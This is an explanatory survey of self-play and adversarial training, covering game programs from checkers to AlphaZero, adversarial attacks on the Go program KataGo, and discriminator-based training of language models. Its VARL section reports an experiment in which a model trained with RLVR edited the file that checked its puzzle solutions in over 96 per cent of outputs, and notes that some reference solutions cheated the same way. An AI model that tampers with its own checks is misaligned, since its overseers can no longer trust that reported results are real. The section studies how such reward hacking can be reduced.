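Self-play dates from the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored positions with a formula that added up features such as each side's number of pieces, and it learned how much weight to give each feature. It played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero so that it wouldn't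 stay stuck. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn to outplay the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of play.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, used a neural network to forecast a game's result from any position. It played both sides, always choosing the move with the best forecast. After each move it adjusted its earlier forecasts towards the newest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network began with random parameters, so the first games could last thousands of moves. But Tesauro (1995) found in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that after 200,000 games, a version given only the checkers' positions matched an earlier program that had learned from expert games. A later version, which also used hand-designed features, lost a 40-game session against Bill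 Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

Tesauro partly credited the dice, which forced the program into a wide range of positions. Without dice, he warned, self-play might explore only a narrow range and produce "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go, which have no dice.

### AlphaGo started from human games

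Go is too large for exhaustive search. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board, therefore used neural networks to decide which moves to consider and how to evaluate the positions they led to. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained them in three stages:

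1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online server. On new positions it picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time.
2. A copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A policy gradient then adjusted it, with $\Psi = +1$ for every move of a won game and −1 for every move of a lost one. The varied opponents kept it from overfitting to its current self. It went on to win more than 80 per cent of its games against the network it had started from.
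3. A value network learned to forecast the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. An earlier attempt with whole human games had failed because the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position per game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. The policy trained only on human moves worked better in this search than the stronger self-play policy, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

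### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate networks with a single one that starts from random parameters. It takes a board position $s$, with the recent moves, and has two outputs. One is a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$. The other is a forecast $v$ of the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. Training repeats four steps:

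1. **Search.** From the current position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a path through the tree of possible moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the forecast to the average for every move on the path.
2. **Move.** The program counts how often the simulations tried each move from the current position and converts the counts into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks a move at random with these probabilities, and after that it plays the most visited one.
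3. **Result.** The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 or −1.
4. **Update.** For each position, training moves the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the search's $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and its forecast $v$ towards the result $z$.

At each point on a path, the simulation takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the average forecast for the move so far and $U$ is a bonus:

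$$U(s,a) = k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, and $k$ is a constant. The bonus favours moves with a high $P$ and shrinks as the search tries them.

Suppose only two moves are worth considering, and the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average forecast of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average of 0.3. With $k = 1$, A's total is 0.1 + 0.7 × 10/81 ≈ 0.19 and B's is 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/21 ≈ 0.44, so the next simulation tries B. If B still looks better as the search continues and ends with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, which reverses the network's ranking of the two moves.

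The loss for each position is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If $v$ was 0.2 and the player won, it is 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. In the example it is −(0.25 log 0.7 + 0.75 log 0.3) ≈ 0.99, and it would reach its minimum of 0.56 if the network gave 0.25 and 0.75. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters, which limits overfitting.

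Go has no element of chance, so AlphaGo Zero adds randomness. It picks the opening moves at random, and it mixes noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that every move has some chance of being tried. To check for progress, each new version plays 400 games against the best one so far, and it must win more than 55 per cent of them to take over generating the training games.

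AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee match, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play version overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

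### An equal opponent and a better search

One of the two sources of training signal in AlphaGo Zero is an opponent of equal strength. A player that wins 99 per cent of its games learns little from most results, because it already predicted them correctly. A player that plays itself wins about half of its games however strong it becomes, so the results stay informative without a filter like *DAPO*'s.

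A result is only one number for a whole game, so the original AlphaGo's policy gradient reinforced every move in a won game, including the mistakes. Search, the other source of improvement, provides a target for each move that assigns a probability to every point on the board and to passing. Training the network towards this target helps because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

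After a longer training run of 40 days and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues measured how much the search adds. They used Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. With search, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui.

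The search can outperform the network it relies on because it also uses the rules of the game. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, and towards the end of a game some simulations reach finished positions, where the search uses the actual result instead of the network's forecast. Earlier in the game, averaging many forecasts reduces the effect of any single error. But if the network misjudges every position of a certain kind, the average will be wrong too.

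### Chess, shogi and what the rules supply

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It dropped the contest between new and old versions, so the latest network always generated the games. It also forecast the expected result rather than the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, trained a separate network for each game:

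| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. An earlier report, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), used 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won all the later matches, which were played under tournament time limits and included games against a newer Stockfish, games against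 a version with a strong library of openings, and games from a range of starting positions.

AlphaZero started without human examples, but the rules determined the exact result of every game, so nobody had to judge the millions of games it learned from. In Go, this required choosing a suitable version of the scoring rules. People end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and the scoring rules they use are not well defined until the players have settled the borders. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which a program can apply to any position.

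The rules also define every legal move, so the program can list the moves in each position and calculate their exact effects, which makes the search possible. Tesauro had pointed out that robotics and financial markets lack this advantage, because nobody can simulate the whole environment.

Finally, the two players in Go and chess have the same task, so one network can play both sides and learn from the winning and losing play in every decisive game. Neither side can therefore get far ahead of the other, whereas a GAN's discriminator can get far ahead of its generator.

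### A critic that forecasts

AlphaGo Zero's value output is an ordinary value function, so it acts as a critic, while the opposition in self-play comes from the other player.

TD-Gammon chose good moves even though its estimates of positions were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and the difference between a good move and a bad one can be much smaller than that. Tesauro explained that the positions it compared were very similar, so the network made almost the same error on all of them and usually ranked them correctly.

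Value functions came into language-model training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. In PPO, a second model, the value function, forecasts the final reward after each token (a word or part of a word). If the forecast drops from 0.8 to 0.3 during a solution, the training program can attribute the drop to the tokens written in between. But a value function for a large model takes a lot of compute and is hard to train, so many developers stopped using one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) instead compare several answers to the same question, as *DAPO* does. RLOO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers from its own reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and one answer out of four is right, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3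 ≈ −0.33.

These methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution has nine sound steps and then a mistake, the update makes all ten steps less likely. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked why ordinary value functions had not solved this problem. They froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained critics of different sizes to predict how often it would complete a partial solution correctly. Critics with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters had nearly the same error, and results varied widely between runs with different random starting points.

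Their explanation is that an ordinary critic must produce its forecast in a single pass through the network. Results from complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more consecutive steps of calculation than one pass allows, however large the network is. Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the training program divides by 10. The prompt includes the size and recent success rate of the model solving the problem.

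This critic learns by reinforcement learning too. If its forecast is $\hat v$ and the finished solution earns $r$, which is 1 or 0, the critic's reward is

$$R = 1-(r-\hat v)^2$$

Suppose the solution will succeed 30 per cent of the time. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.54. The critic does best by giving the true probability.

The forecasts improved. With eight possible next steps, GenAC picked the best one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary critic and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. GenAC's error also fell as the model grew. Training on the outcomes of this generator was essential. Without that training, GPT-5, a much stronger general model, had an error of 0.129 with the same prompt, against 0.051 for the trained critic. A good forecast depends on what the generator is likely to do next, as well as whether the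 solution is correct so far.

The gain for the generator was smaller. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 51.9 per cent with GenAC, 50.4 with an ordinary value function, 50.2 with GRPO and 49.9 with RLOO. GenAC needed about 2.1 times as much computation per training round as standard PPO, and GRPO scored higher on one of the six benchmarks, AIME 2025 (22.9 per cent against 21.9). Shan and colleagues tested GenAC only on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The reward still came from that check, and the forecast served only as a baseline. AlphaGo Zero relies more heavily on its value function, because its search looks for moves that lead to high forecasts.

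### Does beating oneself mean being hard to beat?

In self-play, a player can keep beating its previous version without becoming hard to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, if training always finds the best response to the latest version, the player switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, and after three rounds is back at rock. The equilibrium is to choose each option at random a third of the time, but successive versions circle it without reaching it, as the two networks in a GAN can circle theirs.

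In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past choices. Suppose two players both start with rock and keep their current choice whenever another is only equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. They still cycle, but each run is a smaller share of the history, so the average gets closer to one third for each choice.

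One measure of the improvement is how much an opponent could gain per game by exploiting the average, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After 10 rounds the history is 1 rock, 3 papers and 6 scissors, and an opponent who always plays rock would gain 0.3. The best response gains 0.11 after 64 rounds, when the history is 28 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors, and 0.027 after 976 rounds. The safe strategy is the average, though, because the latest choice is still a single option that is easy to beat.

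DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, was trained using a population of players called a league. The main players trained against themselves and against stored earlier versions of players in the league, with more games against those that were hard to beat. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses and did not have to be good at the game in general. Some trained only against the current main players, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The league stored copies of the exploiters, so the main players had to learn to beat their strategies and remain able to do so.

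The original AlphaGo's pool of earlier opponents offered some of this protection. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the pool, which seemed harmless for a while. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations they had expected from earlier work. Some researchers also argued that in real games such as Go, cycles become rarer as players get stronger. On that view, a program far above human level should have few cycles left.

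### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did, and its strongest version is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to beat it. Each adversary started from random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, then faced later versions and versions that searched more as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversaries used KataGo's network in their search to predict its replies, but they had no access to its parameters and could only make legal moves.

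The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by leaving a few stones in territory that KataGo had surrounded. Human players would agree that such stones are dead, but under Tromp–Taylor scoring KataGo loses the territory unless it captures them. KataGo passed before capturing them, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game and gave it the win. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

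Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary, which found a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. This "cyclic" attack won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

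The adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the adversary. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though KataGo plays far above human level. Other Go programs share the weakness. The adversary won some games against strong programs it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

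The rules scored every training game correctly, but they can correct the network only on positions that occur in its games. If both players overlook the danger to a ring-shaped group, neither tries to capture it, so no result reveals the mistake. More search helps only partly, because it relies on the same faulty predictions. Tesauro warned of much the same problem in 1995, describing a strategy that is consistent against itself over a narrow range of positions. The noise in self-play makes the program try unusual single moves, but surrounding a group that both players believe is safe would take a long series of deliberate moves.

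### Three defences

People can quickly learn to defend against the cyclic attack, and a Go program can practise as much as its developers like, so the weakness seems easy to remove once it is known. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, training new adversaries against the defended program each time.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them by starting at most a few tenths of a per cent of its self-play games from positions that contain the cyclic attack. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but it lost to new versions of the cyclic attack and to a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating positions.

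The next defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, playing 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but it still often lost to the last one and to another adversary that had never played the intermediate versions.

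The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the network's design. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which process the board starting from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached a professional level but had the same weakness.

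| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
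| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race version won only 4 per cent when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. But training the adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, and none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player. The attacks differed mainly in the size and shape of the ring and in the stones inside it. These are minor variations to a person, but the network apparently learned to handle particular examples rather than the general idea of a surrounded ring.

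With the convolutional design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions does little to make a program explore. They suggest training with a population of different players, as in AlphaStar's league, or against a much larger collection of attacks. The computation required is an obstacle to the second option, since finding the attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

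*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding a player's weaknesses with less computation. It searches directly for a varied set of situations in which the player does badly, without training an adversary, and it works with any kind of player.

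## Can a discriminator teach a language model to write?

Rules can't determine whether a paragraph is well written the way they determine who won a game of Go. But a discriminator can learn to tell good human writing, which is plentiful, from a language model's output, much as a GAN's discriminator learns to tell photographs from generated images. The discriminator measures only how closely an output resembles the human writing it was trained on.

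### Turning the discriminator's score into a reward

A GAN's generator needs an output that can change by small amounts. A language model picks tokens from a fixed list, and no token is a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the discriminator can't pass back a useful gradient. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) credit this objection to Ian Goodfellow and add that a discriminator scores finished text, but the generator chooses one token at a time.

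Their solution uses the discriminator's score as a reward. The text so far is the situation and the next token is the action, so a policy gradient can train the generator without any gradient from the discriminator. To value a token in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN has the generator complete the sentence $N$ times and averages the discriminator's scores for the results:

$$Q(y_{1:t-1}, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}\big)$$

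Suppose the generator has written "The cat sat on the" and picks "mat". If four completions score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the token's value is their average, 0.5. If it picks "of" and all four completions score 0.1, the value is 0.1. These values replace $\Psi$ in the policy gradient. After each round of updates, the discriminator trains on the generator's new output.

In the same year, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning, which applies this idea to agents that act in an environment. The discriminator compares the agent's behaviour with an expert's, and its score replaces a hand-designed reward.

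Researchers wanted to train language models against a discriminator to avoid a problem with ordinary likelihood training. In likelihood training, a model predicts each token of a human text from the ones before it, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual token. The model therefore always continues human text during training, but in use it continues its own text, where one odd word can lead to another. Many researchers suspected that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, made generated text incoherent. Adversarial training avoids it because the discriminator scores text that the generator produced itself.

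The first results were encouraging. Yu and colleagues mixed 20 human-written Chinese poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from a likelihood-trained model, then asked 70 experts which were human-written. The experts judged 60 per cent of the real poems to be human-written, compared with 54 per cent of SeqGAN's and 42 per cent of the likelihood-trained model's.

However, training was fragile. If the generator received many updates for each update of the discriminator, the discriminator's scores became misleading. Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017) also argued in *ACTUAL* that random completions make the gradient very noisy, which limits the method to short text. They added a value function that predicts the discriminator's final score after each token. Even so, the generator learned nothing meaningful unless it was first trained with likelihood and the value function was also pretrained.

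### Why likelihood training did better

Many early studies measured only quality. A model that repeats one good sentence can get a perfect score on such a measure, and mode collapse pushes GANs towards this kind of repetition. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this was by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours its most probable tokens. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes text more fluent and less varied without any training.

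A standard test used artificial text from a small network with random parameters. Each model's score measured how improbable its output was under that same network, so lower scores were better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, a later design called LeakGAN scored 7.04, and a likelihood-trained model scored 9.40. But the likelihood-trained model scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. At a temperature close to zero, it produced the same sequence every time and scored 4.58, the best result of all.

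Caccia and colleagues therefore ran the models at many temperatures and compared their quality at equal levels of variety. On news sentences, likelihood training beat every adversarial method at every level. At a temperature of 0.8, for example, the likelihood-trained model's sentences overlapped more with real news than LeakGAN's did (0.32 against 0.27), which indicates higher quality. They also overlapped less with one another (0.41 against 0.51), which indicates more variety. The setup favored GANs, since the researchers built one that combined improvements from several papers and tried six times as many settings for it as for the likelihood-trained model.

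The variety of the generator's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the best GANs were those that had changed least since likelihood training. Exposure bias apparently did less harm than the difficulty of learning from the discriminator's reward. One reason is that likelihood training provides a target for every token, while the discriminator provides one number for a whole sentence. Likelihood training also penalises omissions. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to a word in the training text, the loss for that word is 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The discriminator scores only what the generator writes, so a generator that has stopped producing some kind of sentence gets no feedback about the omission.

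*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap with likelihood training and did slightly better on one measure, though another measure still suggested that likelihood training produced more varied text.

### Preferring human text to the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no separate discriminator. It starts from a collection of prompts with human responses. In each round, the current model $p_t$ writes its own response $y'$ to each prompt $x$, and a new version $p_\theta$ learns to prefer the human response $y$:

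$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-(s_\theta(x,y)-s_\theta(x,y'))}\right)\right], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

This is the loss of an RLHF reward model, but the score $s_\theta$ comes from the language model itself. It measures how much more probable the new version makes a response than the previous version did, and $\lambda$ is a constant. At the start of a round the two versions are identical, so every score is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If an update doubles the probability of the human response and halves the probability of the model's own response, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626. The new version writes the responses for the next round.

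The process reaches equilibrium when the model's responses have the same distribution as the human ones. Every pair is then as likely to occur with $y$ and $y'$ swapped, and swapping changes a lead of $d$ to $-d$. The average of $\log(1+e^{-d})$ and $\log(1+e^{d})$ is at least $\log 2$, so no update can lower the loss.

SPIN cannot improve a model beyond that equilibrium. If one in ten of the human answers is wrong, the ideal SPIN model also gets one in ten wrong. Self-play in Go has no such limit because the rules reward any winning move, even one that no person has played.

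In practice, similar training can fall well short of the ceiling. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used a method closely related to SPIN as a baseline, training a model over three rounds to prefer an expert's answer to its own. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the score GPT-5 gave its poems from 57.4 to 69.8 out of 100, but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 39.0 to 34.2 per cent.

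### Imitating a closed model

Researchers returned to separate discriminators in 2025, first for distillation, in which a small student language model learns from a larger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, developers usually see only its text, not the probabilities behind it. According to *SODA* (2026), the standard method is likelihood training on the teacher's responses.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead made the student the generator in an adversarial game. Their method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one score, and its loss for each prompt is

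$$-\log\sigma\big(D(\text{teacher's response})-D(\text{student's response})\big)$$

In one round of preparation, the student learns to imitate the teacher's responses, and the discriminator learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. The student then writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO uses the discriminator's scores as rewards.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the students' responses on a scale where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own reference answer. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 48.7 on the main test set. Likelihood training raised its score to 49.2 and GAD raised it to 50.8, while the teacher scored 51.7. On three other test sets, the student averaged 48.3 both before and after likelihood training, and 50.0 after GAD. Human evaluators also preferred GAD's responses in most comparisons.

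Length may have influenced these scores, since GAD's responses averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 after likelihood training. GPT-4o also graded one response at a time, so the scores could not reveal a loss of variety like the one Caccia and colleagues found. In a toy experiment, GAD did concentrate on the parts of the teacher's distribution that the student could reach and ignored the rest.

Chi and colleagues also tested a discriminator that stopped learning before the student's reinforcement learning began. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

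In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with two students and three judges. GAD's average lead over likelihood training ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, so the advantage is real but small and depends on the judge.

Their analysis also clarifies what the discriminator rewards. If $\tau(y\mid x)$ is the teacher's probability for a response and $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the student output used to train the discriminator, the best possible score is

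$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. The score is high for whatever the teacher does more often than the student, whether or not it is good. Suppose the teacher answers in style A 80 per cent of the time and in style B 20 per cent, while the student does the reverse. Style A then leads by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. Once the student matches the teacher, the lead is zero.

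The target therefore moves with every update, and a discriminator that sees only the latest responses can stop detecting older faults. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps, which raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. If those older responses were split evenly between the two styles, A's lead in the example would fall from 2.77 to 2.01, and the reward would depend less on any one version of the student. Other researchers had already used stored outputs to stabilise adversarial training in image generation and imitation learning.

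*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to the next step, where GRPO converts the scores into advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so eight responses with almost equal scores produce advantages as large as eight responses with widely different scores.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

An expert's answer often leaves out the reasoning that led to it. Cai and colleagues trained models to produce that reasoning without a verifier, using a method called RARO. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees that answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

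The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, each gets a fixed partial reward. Without this option, a critic facing a perfect policy could only guess, which would make the policy's reward noisy. With a tie reward of 0.55, one of the values tested, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure which answer is the expert's.

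The table compares RARO with other ways of using the same expert answers. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For the poems, the score is how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

| Training method | Countdown accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) | Mathematics accuracy (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
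| Likelihood training on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| The same, with reasoning added by the starting model | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Preferring expert answers to the model's own | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR, with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

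RARO outperformed the other methods that don't use a verifier on all three tasks. It came close to RLVR on Countdown but was almost 9 points behind on mathematics, so training with a verifier still works better where one exists.

A critic whose only task is to identify the expert's answer can teach a policy to answer correctly when correct answers look alike. If the policy and the expert both answer 12, the critic cannot tell the answers apart, so its best option is to call a tie. The policy can therefore earn a partial reward by being right. This works less well when many correct answers look different, as with computer programs.

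The trained critic can also help choose between finished answers. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics question and the critic picked one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent.

### Answers that are correct and look human

Where a verifier does exist, it may still miss much of what people care about. A program can pass all its tests and be unreadable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL. The reward for an output $y$ is

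$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the verifier}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the reference collection, and $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input. A wrong answer earns 0 however human it looks. A correct answer earns the probability the discriminator gives it, so an answer given a probability of 0.7 earns 0.7.

Three further rules keep the training stable:

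- The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier. Its scores have no effect on the others, and it would otherwise learn to detect wrong answers instead of unnatural ones.
- Half of the generated examples in each discriminator batch are recent, and half come from a random sample of all passing outputs so far. This helps to prevent the cycling that occurs when a discriminator forgets old faults.
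- The discriminator stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80 per cent, so that it does not get too far ahead of the generator.

The first test was fixing bugs in Python programs. VARL raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as high as RLVR did, and the model's edits were about as small as those of human programmers. The model trained with RLVR tended to rewrite whole functions, despite instructions not to. Training with the discriminator alone taught the model to make small edits but did not improve its accuracy.

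In story writing, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one, so it was not an outside check like a program's tests. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. VARL's stories beat the human ones 22 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent for the starting model. RLVR did slightly better but lost much of its variety. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories, and about 30 per cent were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and much closer to the human distribution.

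The last test measured reward hacking. The model had to solve a number puzzle by completing one file, but it could also edit the file that checked its solution. With RLVR, the model learned to edit the checking file and did so in more than 96 per cent of its outputs, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With VARL, it edited the file in 1 per cent of outputs, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

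Ten per cent of the reference solutions, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, cheated in this way. If half of the generator's passing outputs cheat, the best discriminator gives a cheating output 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64. The reward for cheating falls as cheating becomes more common. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Multiplying the two rewards mattered because a cheating output would still have earned the verifier's full point if they had been added. But if most of the reference solutions had cheated, the same discriminator would have favoured cheating.

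The discriminator's input can also cause errors. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied mainly on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung up and down during training. They used short summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

### What has changed since 2018

Like the recent methods, SeqGAN used likelihood training before the adversarial stage. But SeqGAN's poetry model learned from 16,394 short poems, while the recent generators began as general language models that could already write fluently. Their discriminators can therefore learn finer differences. It still matters that the generator starts close to its target. When Chi and colleagues left out the student's initial imitation of the teacher, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the two apart too easily.

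Discriminators have improved as well. SeqGAN used a small convolutional network, whereas recent discriminators are language models. In RARO, removing the critic's written reasoning lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics by about 5 points, to 35.9 per cent, which is about the same as with likelihood training. A larger discriminator does not necessarily help. Pairing GAD's 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

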